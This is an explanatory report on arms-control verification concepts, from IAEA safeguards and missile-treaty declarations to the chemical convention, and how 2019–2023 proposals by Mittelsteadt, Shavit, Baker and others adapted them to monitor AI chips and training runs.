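# Arms-control verification concepts in early proposals to monitor AI computing power, 2019–2023

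## What verification means in arms control

Arms control verification is the practice of finding out whether states are keeping an agreement that limits their weapons. States developed it for nuclear missiles, nuclear material, nuclear tests and chemical weapons, and since the 1950s they have built up inspectorates, instruments and a vocabulary for it. Between 2019 and 2023 a small group of researchers borrowed concepts from arms control treaties and asked whether the same methods could work for artificial intelligence, particularly for the computing power needed to train large AI models. Matthew Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed ways for inspectors to check whether AI controls certain functions of a military system such as a drone. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed checks on the chips that train large models, and Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification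 and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked for lessons for such checks in the history of nuclear arms control.

### Gathering information and judging it

The United Nations handbook *Coming to Terms with Security* (UNIDIR, 2003) defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. Monitoring is only the gathering, such as photographing missile silos by satellite or sending an inspector to count the missiles inside. Verification also includes deciding whether those photographs and counts show compliance with the treaty.

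Amy Woolf's report for the US Congress, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), divides the process into more stages. The treaty text comes first, because monitors can look for a violation only if the text makes clear what would count as one. Monitoring systems then collect data, which analysts sort and compare across sources. In the evaluation stage, political leaders decide whether the evidence amounts to compliance. If it does not, they decide what to do in a last stage. Woolf calls evaluation essentially political because the data nearly always leave some doubt, and someone has to decide how much it matters.

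A dispute over Soviet nuclear tests in the 1980s shows the difference between monitoring and verification. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, and American seismometers detected the Soviet explosions. But to estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic signal, analysts had to correct for geological differences between the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and the American one in Nevada, and they disagreed about the size of the correction. David Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that in 1987 the American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. President Reagan broke the tie by alleging a "likely" violation, and his successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after the two countries had taken measurements at Semipalatinsk. This is a participant's account, since Hafemeister was the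 State Department's technical lead on testing in 1987 and State was among the agencies that saw no violation. He thinks the charge served partly to relieve pressure from Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

Verification is meant to deter violations as well as detect them. A government considering a violation cannot know how long it would go unnoticed, and UNIDIR argues that this doubt deters even where the monitoring has gaps. Verification also gives honest parties a regular, official way to show that they comply. It does not deter a government that does not mind getting caught, and it cannot replace enforcement.

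Computer scientists use "verification" in a different sense, and Mittelsteadt warns his readers not to confuse the two. In software engineering, it means checking that a program behaves as its designers specified, and the checker normally has access to the program. An arms control inspectorate checks whether a state is keeping a promise, and that state may have every reason to conceal what it is doing. Inspectors can need the software engineer's kind of verification too, for instance to prove that a monitoring program is free of tampering. But a program that passes every software test is no evidence of treaty compliance if the state runs a different one in a building it has never reported. This report uses "verification" only in the arms control sense.

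### How much verification is enough

No treaty is perfectly verifiable, so negotiators must decide how much verification is enough. The best-known standard comes from Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator in the Reagan administration. During the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, a 1987 agreement to scrap a whole class of missiles, Nitze said effective verification meant that if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States could detect it "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. Mittelsteadt adopts this standard as the goal for AI.

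The standard is at bottom a comparison of times. Let *d* be the time from the start of a violation until the other side detects it, *r* the further time the other side needs to respond, and *b* the time the violator needs to turn the violation into an advantage. Verification is effective if

*d* + *r* < *b*.

Each term can cause problems. The IAEA, the agency that inspects civilian nuclear plants, sets the interval between its inspections at one, three or twelve months, depending on how soon a state could make a weapon from the material in question. Baker notes that critics think these intervals are outdated, because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster than when the agency chose them, so *b* has shrunk without a matching reduction in *d*. As for *r*, Woolf reports that many American analysts of the 1970s and 1980s expected their government to detect Soviet cheating but do nothing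 because it lacked the weapons or the will to respond, in which case better monitoring would not have helped.

What counts as militarily significant also depends on the size of the arsenal. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out that hiding 10 per cent of 4,000 warheads matters far less than hiding 10 per cent of 100. In a world without nuclear weapons, they add, one or two hidden warheads could be decisive. They prefer the term "sufficient confidence", and insist that the parties must decide politically what is sufficient.

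In the 1970s American officials asked only for "adequate" verification, by which they meant high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and wanted to detect lesser violations too, because it believed the Soviet Union could do political harm by breaking small rules at will, even if the violations did no military harm. Woolf observes that, in practice, the two standards were much alike when officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate, and Nitze's definition is hard to distinguish from the 1970s standard. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

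The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was a lesser violation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States found the Soviet Union building the radar deep inside Siberia. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, judge that it was unsuited to missile defence and of doubtful military importance. The United States pursued the case anyway because it cast doubt on Soviet compliance with other agreements, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

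### The agreements that supplied the tools

The AI proposals draw on a handful of agreements, which differ in what they limit and in who does the checking.

The oldest system of regular inspection belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. For two decades the agency in practice concentrated on the material and sites that states had declared to it. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 with a model for an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that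 gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Baker notes that many states have still not adopted one.

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their own nuclear missiles in a separate line of treaties. SALT I, concluded in 1972, consisted of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that banned building new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Each side monitored the other's compliance only with its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's. A successor, SALT II, never came into force.

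Large-scale inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 and brought into force the next year. It required them to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*, they eliminated almost 2,700 missiles and carried out about 850 inspections. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, ten years after the last missile was destroyed. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), the lack of inspectors was one reason the treaty was open to violation afterwards. The United States withdrew in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

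Whereas INF had abolished middle-range weapons, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) only reduced long-range ones. It ran from 1994 to 2009, limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and had much more detailed checks than INF. New START, in force from 2011, lowered the ceiling to 1,550 deployed warheads and cut the kinds of inspection from twelve to two. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that this left the United States and Russia without any agreed limit on their long-range nuclear arms for the first time in decades. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no plans for arms control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented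 summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

Under these missile treaties, each side judged the other's compliance itself, with no neutral arbiter, and took complaints to a joint commission. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the treaties mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and included warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. The parties chose these units with some care, since missiles are large and satellites can often find them, while warheads are small and their owners guard the designs closely.

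Some nuclear tests were easier to detect from afar. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, in part because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty followed in 1974. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because too few of the states whose ratification it requires have ratified it. Much of its network of roughly 300 sensor stations already operates, but on-site inspections of suspicious signals cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

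The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapon and has a standing inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Biological Weapons Convention has never had such a body. Members of the chemical convention report relevant facilities, and the OPCW visits them routinely. If a member suspects another of producing chemical weapons elsewhere, it can demand a challenge inspection.

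Mayhew and colleagues contrast the missile treaties, where the parties mainly wanted to know whether declared weapons matched the declaration, with the NPT, where inspectors must also check whether the declaration is complete. Inspectors verifying a limit on AI training would want to know both what a reported data centre is doing and whether any others have gone unreported.

### What an outsider can see of AI training

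An AI chip is a specialised processor that performs vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that provide electricity, cooling and fast connections between them. To produce a model, developers carry out a training run, in which the chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust numbers called weights until the model performs its task well. The weights make up the finished model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it.

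The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This is a total, like the distance a car has driven, whereas a chip's speed is in FLOP per second. A calculation with round figures shows the scale. Take 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and assume that they achieve 40 per cent of that speed over 100 days:

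10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A single chip would need more than 2,700 years for the same run. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site needs a constant 15 megawatts, about as much as a small town. A developer who wants to finish sooner therefore has to buy chips in bulk, house them and find a power supply, which leaves traces in sales records, on the electricity grid and in satellite images. This is the main reason Baker confines his analysis to training on industrial quantities of specialised chips, where verification looks relatively feasible.

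The traces reveal much less about what the chips are doing. The same hardware can train a new model, answer questions using an old one, or run a scientific simulation, and the building looks the same from outside. Its power consumption might offer hints, but would hardly reveal what is in the training data or what the model can do. Mittelsteadt lists "invisibility" among the obstacles to AI verification, because algorithms run without obvious outward signs. He was writing about military machines, but the difficulty is at least as great for a data centre. The finished model is even harder to spot, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

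The evidence inspectors need depends on the rule that states want to verify. Verifying a limit on the number of chips at a site would require little knowledge of what runs on them. In one of Baker's examples, developers would have to stop training a large model once its skill at cyberattacks reached a certain level on an agreed test. To verify that, inspectors would need evidence from inside the computation.

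## The AI proposals that borrowed from arms control, and how to judge a borrowing

The first writers to draw on arms control for AI were mostly worried about weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The older works tend to draw on the first years of the atomic bomb or deal with military AI. More recent ones often draw on the IAEA, the NPT and the missile treaties, and treat AI as having both civilian and military uses. The proposals that led to the monitoring of computing power made a similar shift between 2019 and 2023, from armed drones to data centres.

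### Norms, experts and company promises

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) drew three political lessons from the nuclear record, but no method for checking what another state is doing. The first two are that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can push governments towards agreement. The third is a warning that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", which complex systems produce even when everyone follows the rules, so promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

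Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, came closer to borrowing from arms control, although their main subject was companies. The 59 authors, from universities, AI developers and research institutes, wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders can support or challenge with evidence. One of their questions was how a developer could know that its competitors were not cutting corners on safety. This is an arms control problem with companies in place of states, and the paper includes an appendix on arms control.

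Three of the ten recommendations in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" concern hardware. One is to build security features into AI chips, or at least to agree on good practice for using secure hardware. Another is for governments to fund more computing power for academic researchers, so that they can check companies' claims. The third is for one or more AI laboratories to measure in great detail how much computing power a single project uses, and to report whether others could do the same. In arms control terms, a laboratory that publishes such a figure has made a declaration, which someone else still has to check.

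### Inspecting a drone

Mittelsteadt's February 2021 proposals were about machines such as military drones. If a treaty required a human to decide when a drone fires, a foreign inspector would have to find out whether an AI could make that decision instead. Many experts had assumed the inspector would need to read all the drone's software, since an AI program could be hidden in any part left unread. Militaries were unlikely to allow that, and inspectors would struggle to understand the code anyway, especially the parts produced by machine learning.

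But a drone has separate subsystems for tasks such as navigation, communications, targeting and firing, and Mittelsteadt argued that inspectors need to look only at the few relevant to the treaty. The owner would sort the subsystems into quarantine zones and verification zones. Quarantine zones would stay closed, and inspectors would assume that they contain AI. The operating system, usually a closely guarded secret, would go there. Verification zones would be open, so that inspectors could examine their code or hardware and trace where their instructions come from.

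In his example, the subsystem that releases the drone's weapons is a verification zone, while fuel management, like many other parts, stays closed. The inspector checks the weapons subsystem for AI, then traces its inputs to their source. If the weapons subsystem can take orders from a quarantine zone, the inspector cannot rule out that an AI controls the use of force. The drone complies if those orders come only from open subsystems without AI and trace back to a human operator.

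This works only if there is a reliable barrier between the zones. The simplest is a physical one, since a navigation computer with no connection to the weapon cannot fire it. Where subsystems have to communicate, Mittelsteadt proposed a checkpoint, a short program that screens every instruction entering the verification zone and blocks those from unauthorised sources. Inspectors would then have one small piece of code to understand. A checkpoint could also, for instance, let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but not the order to fire. In that case, inspectors could establish that the order came from a person, but not whether the person had the time or knowledge to question the coordinates, so Maas's doubts about human control would still apply.

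For states unwilling to show any code, Mittelsteadt suggested a cruder check: opening the drone and looking for AI chips. These have recognisable features, such as circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers and memory placed close to the processor. If the weapons subsystem has no such chip, and nothing connects it to a subsystem that does, an AI probably does not control it. He relied on a McKinsey forecast that within five years 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be designed specifically for AI. He also admitted that an ordinary processor can run AI, usually more slowly, and that the slower speed may be enough for a small drone. So he recommended the check only as a first pass, best suited to large, fast machines that need the extra speed.

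Neither inspection's findings stay reliable for long, because the owner can load new software as soon as the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt's main remedy was cryptographic hashing. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. He demonstrated this by hashing the Book of Genesis, which turned its 39,808 words into a string of 64 characters.

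Let *c* be the code that the inspectors approved and *H* the hash function. They keep only *H*(*c*), which reveals nothing useful about the code. On the next visit they compute *H*(*c*′) for the code *c*′ that they find. If

*H*(*c*′) ≠ *H*(*c*),

someone has altered it. Mittelsteadt also imagined a device on the drone that would hash the code from time to time and broadcast the result.

The weakness Mittelsteadt discussed was that someone might break the hash function, which he rightly thought very improbable. An owner could cheat more easily by submitting the approved code for hashing while the drone runs something else. The method therefore needs a device that reads the code actually in use and that the owner cannot deceive. Mittelsteadt described his hashing device as theoretical.

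Another of his ideas avoids reading the code. Electronic devices give off faint electromagnetic radiation (Van Eck radiation) in a pattern that depends on the code they are running. A sensor on the drone would record the normal patterns after an inspection and report any that did not match. It could detect that the code had changed, but not whether the new code was an AI. Mittelsteadt saw this as an advantage because the sensor would reveal few secrets. In research funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency, a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time, but the researchers were looking only for malware. A sensor on a drone would also have to cope with ageing circuits, radar jamming and AI software that changes as it learns, problems Mittelsteadt left to engineers. He also considered scrambling the code so that inspectors could keep a copy without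 understanding it. According to DARPA, the best scrambling methods of the time took about a day to crack.

He acknowledged that most existing weapons are too interconnected to divide into zones, that checkpoints might slow them down, and that openness to inspectors may also help hackers. He assumed that a state with enough will and money would get around any of the checks, and called his report "a list of possibilities, not answers". Most of the list comes from computer security, but the visiting inspector and Nitze's standard for how good the checks have to be come from arms control.

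### Lessons from 1946

The next month, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examined the Baruch Plan, which predated all of the treaties. The United States presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, proposing that an international authority control the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. The plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group had concluded that inspections would not be enough, so it proposed an authority that would own all the raw material for nuclear fuel and have a monopoly on activities with military applications. States would be left with safer activities, such as running power stations.

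To make the power stations safe, the planners counted on "denaturing" the fuel by mixing in another isotope (a variant of the same element) that would spoil it for bombs and be hard to remove. They wrote that a state with enough engineering skill could reverse the process. Other scientists attacked the idea soon after the plan became public, and it turned out not to work. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a technology is easier to control when its dangerous and productive uses can "each be cleanly, verifiably, and robustly separated".

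They think the Baruch Plan would probably have failed anyway. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and each side mistrusted the other. Transparency also conflicted with security, a problem the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman had described in general terms in 2020. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would have given up little in return, and could have abandoned the plan afterwards and kept the information.

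Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is one historical case, and that AI differs from nuclear technology in many ways. Private companies lead its development, it is already spread across the economy, and its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. Verification is another difference they list. A state can detect nuclear tests or new missile sites by itself, and governments seemed able to control the nuclear supply chain with little disruption to industry, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that either is as true of AI.

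### From smart weapons to training runs

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, surveyed a much longer history, from ancient prohibitions on poison to the ban on cluster munitions. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) attributes the success of arms control to its desirability and feasibility. States have to want a limit, which depends on how horrible and how useful they find the weapon. They also need a clear rule they can keep and some way to check on one another, and it helps if few states are involved. On this account, most states have given up chemical weapons but nuclear disarmament remains out of reach because nuclear weapons, though more horrible, are far more useful to the states that have them.

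Scharre and Lamberth thought the closest parallel to regulating military AI was the attempt between 1868 and 1938 to regulate the new weapons of the industrial age, such as submarines, aircraft and poison gas. States limited particular weapons without trying to ban the engine or the science of chemistry. Similarly, a "no AI" agreement would be hopelessly vague, but states might agree on narrower limits.

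Scharre and Lamberth considered several ways to verify limits on military AI. One is to limit features that outsiders can observe, whatever software is inside. Some Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify, and a treaty against swarms of intelligent killer drones could likewise ban all small armed drones. States could also agree on how autonomous ships must behave near other vessels, since other navies can observe that behavior. Scharre and Lamberth considered software inspection weak as long as the owner could change the software afterwards. They cited Mittelsteadt's continuous monitoring as a possible remedy, but noted that if a military improved its software just before a conflict, the monitor could raise an alarm and lead others to think the military had broken the treaty.

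In Lamberth and Scharre's 2022 report, restricting computing hardware was the last option and depended on many conditions. Their *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2023, gave it much more space. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, and the United States had restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China. Lamberth and Scharre reported that the computing used to train leading models had grown ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022, and argued that training is the best point of control because it takes far more computing than using the finished model. Controls could work even if some chips got through, since a violator would need a great many. But controlling chips achieves much less once somebody has released or stolen a model, as had happened with Meta's LLaMA.

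Two months earlier, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had dealt entirely with training in data centres. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) This changed what inspectors would look for. Mittelsteadt was concerned with chips that run a finished AI inside a weapon, and finding one in the wrong subsystem was itself a warning. Inspectors at a data centre already know that it contains AI chips, so they need to find out what those chips have computed.

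Shavit's answer has three layers. On the chip, built-in software would occasionally save a weight snapshot, a copy of whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. At the data centre, the developer would keep a training transcript, a record of each run's data, settings and intermediate weights, and use it to show inspectors that the snapshots came from a permitted run. In the supply chain, governments would track the chips so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large run. The layers depend on one another, because inspectors could learn little from a snapshot without a transcript, and neither would help with chips they did not know about.

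He intended the design both for governments that regulate companies and for states that check each other. In both cases he assumed that the Prover, the party showing that it complies, might cheat, but only if it could still look innocent to the Verifier, the party checking. Arms control inspections try to deter the same kind of opponent.

Baker, whose study followed in April, started instead with the nuclear treaties and then considered whether hardware checks like Shavit's would face any obstacle worse than those inspectors had already overcome. He thought they would not, given enough preparation. He knew of no earlier research that had looked closely at verification in the nuclear comparison.

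### The small debt to chemical arms control

The Chemical Weapons Convention contributed little to these proposals, although its inspectorate has long experience with private industry. Baker studied only nuclear agreements. In a note, he names the convention and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe as the only other major arms control agreements since the Second World War with verification requirements, but he does not discuss them further. CNAS uses chemical weapons mainly to explain why states want some bans more than others.

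Mittelsteadt took a standard and a precedent from the convention's history, but no method of inspection. He found the standard, Nitze's, in a 1996 Senate report on the convention, though Nitze had been talking about missiles. He also cited the United States, which was still making the changes the convention required more than twenty years after joining, as proof that states will undertake slow and difficult work for a treaty. But that work was destroying old weapons, which is poor evidence that a state would redesign the weapons it keeps so that foreigners can inspect them.

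The neglect matters because a cloud company's data centre has more in common with the commercial chemical plants that OPCW inspectors visit than with a missile base. Cloud companies and chemical plant owners both have customers and trade secrets to protect.

### Four questions for a borrowed tool

Whether a tool from an old treaty would work on AI depends on why it worked in the first place. Four questions help to find out:

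1. What job did the tool do in its treaty?
2. What physical or legal fact made it work?
3. Does the AI case have that fact, or have the authors named a substitute?
4. Did the authors test the fit, or at least admit the gap?

The four questions are for proposals that need the borrowed tool itself to work, not for every comparison. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness, for example by supplying concepts or by making ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. She is replying to critics, who often dismiss the nuclear analogy because AI is digital, has countless civilian uses and is largely in private hands. It can also be useful to discover that a nuclear method would fail for AI.

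Shavit's opening comparison is a good test case. He writes that a system for distinguishing safe from dangerous training might seem infeasible, but that states have built something similar before. In his account, the same kinds of centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so in 1970 states adopted the NPT and gave the IAEA the task of verifying that they kept to peaceful uses. This history is a little imprecise, since the IAEA dates from 1957 and the large producers still enriched most of their uranium by gaseous diffusion in 1970. But his point still holds, because it depends only on states having accepted inspections of a technology with both peaceful and military uses.

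The comparison needs more support as a guide to how the inspections would work. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material and looks for signs that a state has diverted or hidden some. Shavit's Verifier might have to check the total computing used in a training run, the content of the training data, or the finished model's score on a test of dangerous skills. Total computing is a quantity, like the mass of uranium in a store, but the other two checks require judgements about content that have no close counterpart in the IAEA's accounts.

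The IAEA's work relies partly on the physical properties of nuclear material. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and give off radiation. Enrichment also changes the uranium itself. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, while bomb material typically contains around 90 per cent, so an inspector with the right instrument can tell them apart long after the centrifuges have stopped. The IAEA's work also relies on a legal obligation, since NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept inspection.

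Training has no such natural marker. Shavit concedes that an observer cannot easily tell whether a developer is training a model for the good of society or for crime, since the hardware is the same and only the code and data may differ. He proposes using snapshots and transcripts together to create a trace. Chipmakers would have to build part of this system, and it would have to survive in chips that a hostile government might own for years. He offers no substitute for the legal duty, and says only that the technical means should be ready if governments ever want such rules. As evidence that they might, he cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles in return for certainty about American ones.

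Shavit did not test the comparison with the IAEA, but he acknowledged gaps in his own design. He presented it as a set of unsolved technical problems and said that if they proved unsolvable, the design would have to be changed or its goals scaled back. The planners of 1946 had also admitted in print that denaturing was imperfect, but they still relied on it. Shavit conceded that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the security features he needed, and that governments might never find some of them. His system also could not stop a forbidden model from spreading once someone had trained it. Unlike stolen uranium, which an inspector can take back, a model's weights can be copied without anyone noticing.

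## Declarations: reporting what one has

A declaration is a party's formal report of the items, sites or activities that a treaty covers. Inspectors can rarely search a whole country, but a declaration lets them visit a particular building and check whether its contents match the report. Baker argues that declarations help even when a state lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. If Russia reported only its total number of intercontinental missiles, another state would need to know about many of its bases to show that the figure was false, but if Russia reports the number at each base, a visit to one base can be enough to show that the declaration is false.

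To go undetected, a false declaration also has to agree with every other record. In its first inspections in North Korea, the IAEA found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Syria faced a similar problem after Israel bombed a building there that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

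### Material, missiles and chemicals

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard IAEA agreement for NPT members without nuclear weapons, a state must report every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. Plant operators keep accounts for each area of a plant, much as a shop keeps track of its stock. They take the opening stock *S*₀, add receipts *R*, subtract shipments *D*, and compare the result with a physical count *S*₁ at the end of the period:

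*U* = (*S*₀ + *R* − *D*) − *S*₁.

The IAEA calls *U* "material unaccounted for". A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30 should have 110 left. If a count shows 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Theft could explain the gap, but so could imprecise measurements or material stuck in pipes. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of how much a state needs for one weapon (8 kilograms for plutonium). Baker reports that critics think a weapon could be made with between an eighth and half of the agency's figures.

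Missiles are easier to count than AI chips. Under INF, START and New START, each side told the other the locations and dimensions of its missiles, updated the data, and gave notice when it destroyed one. Mayhew and colleagues note that the INF parties listed their bases and support facilities in a memorandum attached to the treaty. Inspectors went only to declared sites, and each government relied on its satellites and other intelligence to find any missiles elsewhere.

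The Chemical Weapons Convention requires separate declarations for weapons and for industry. Within 30 days of becoming bound by the treaty, a state must report whether it has chemical weapons, how many and where, and list any plants that have made them since 1946. Every year it must also report on commercial plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. For thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas, the threshold is one tonne a year. For phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now used to make plastics, it is 30 tonnes. States therefore declare activities as well as stocks, because the yearly reports cover each plant's activities in the past year and those expected in the next.

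### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by working through the declared items, but completeness is much harder to check because they have to look for items that aren't listed. For example, inspectors may notice an empty place where a declared missile has been removed from its base, but they have no known place to check for a missile that was never declared.

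Iraq's secret weapons programme exposed this weakness in nuclear safeguards. It ran partly in buildings next to those IAEA inspectors were visiting, and became known only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, compared its effect on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on nuclear safety.

Baker reports several explanations for why the negotiators of the early 1970s left such a gap, though he notes that the experts offering them cite little evidence. The negotiators may have expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plant. They may also have thought that few states could build a complete nuclear industry in secret, or that no state would let inspectors roam its territory. The IAEA also had no good method of finding hidden plants.

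After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as sampling surfaces for stray particles of nuclear material. The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that adopt it to also declare mines and mills, other buildings on nuclear sites, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. A state can still leave a centrifuge workshop off its declaration, but if the workshop is discovered, the omission is evidence against it. Before the protocol, the state could say that nobody had asked about the workshop.

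The record since then is much better for correctness than for completeness. Baker found no known attempt in about fifty years to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under such agreements without the IAEA noticing. For states without an Additional Protocol, the agency draws no conclusion about whether undeclared facilities exist. In 2021, it was still evaluating the question for 60 of the 132 states with both the agreement and the protocol in force. The chemical convention has had similar trouble. Syria joined in 2013 and had to amend its declaration repeatedly after inspectors found gaps and inconsistencies.

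### Accounts for chips

Baker's proposal for AI follows the nuclear model closely. Each state would report to an international organisation the location, technical specification and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and of every machine there that makes such chips. States would keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, warehouses and scrapping facilities, or briefly in transit between them. Baker presents these chip accounts to show that nuclear methods can be adapted, and says explicitly that they are not a policy recommendation.

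Declaring the chipmaking machines helps inspectors check that the chip declarations are complete. Baker reasons that a chip at an undeclared location was either made in secret or moved there from a declared location. Secret production would need an undeclared factory, undeclared machines in a declared factory, or declared machines making more chips than the owner reports. If inspectors can detect all of these, and can also detect diversion from every place where chips are allowed, then no large number of chips can be missing. He would also have inspectors search for hidden data centres as a backup.

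Shavit proposed building his directory of chip owners by tracking chips from the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with the fine circuitry that efficient training needs, so monitors could count the output there without relying on buyers' honesty. They would then follow the chips through cutting and packaging, which involve more companies, and the last holder would be responsible for any that disappeared. When a chip reached its final owner, an international consortium would record its identifier under the owner's name, and would update the entry if the owner resold or damaged the chip. Shavit would exempt the few data-centre chips that individuals buy.

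The directory is mainly meant to stop a Prover from under-reporting its chips. If a company owns 100,000 chips and declares 80,000, it can train a forbidden model on the other 20,000, and inspectors will find nothing however many of the declared chips they examine.

Chip accounts could be more complete and more exact than nuclear ones. Comprehensive safeguards leave out uranium mines and mills, partly because the big producers objected, so the IAEA cannot start with all the uranium a state has mined and trace where it went. A count at the chip factory would provide that starting point. Chips are also whole objects, so the accounts should balance exactly, without the allowance that nuclear accounts make for material left in pipes.

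Chips do wear out, however, and an owner could report working ones as scrap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore count broken chips as working until an international body certified their destruction. States would also have to give the body 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for its approval.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have chipmakers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry. If buyers also had to report, inspectors could compare the two accounts of each sale. Customs data show how useful such comparisons can be. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion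 of exports. Epoch considers the difference consistent with chip smuggling. Customs categories are too broad to identify the missing chips, but a register of chip identifiers might make that possible.

### Declaring what the chips did

An accurate account of a state's chips would be enough to verify a limit on their number, but not a rule about training, because training doesn't leave a mark on chips the way enrichment does on uranium. To verify a training rule, states would also have to declare what they used the chips for.

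Some arms control treaties did require reports of activities. Under START, each side gave the other the measurements that its missiles transmitted during test flights. But the other side could also track the flights by radar and intercept the transmissions, which the treaty barred both sides from encrypting except in a few cases a year. A false report could therefore contradict the other government's own recordings. No such independent record exists for a training run inside a data centre. The annual industry reports required by the Chemical Weapons Convention are a closer precedent, because they cover routine commercial work that outsiders cannot see.

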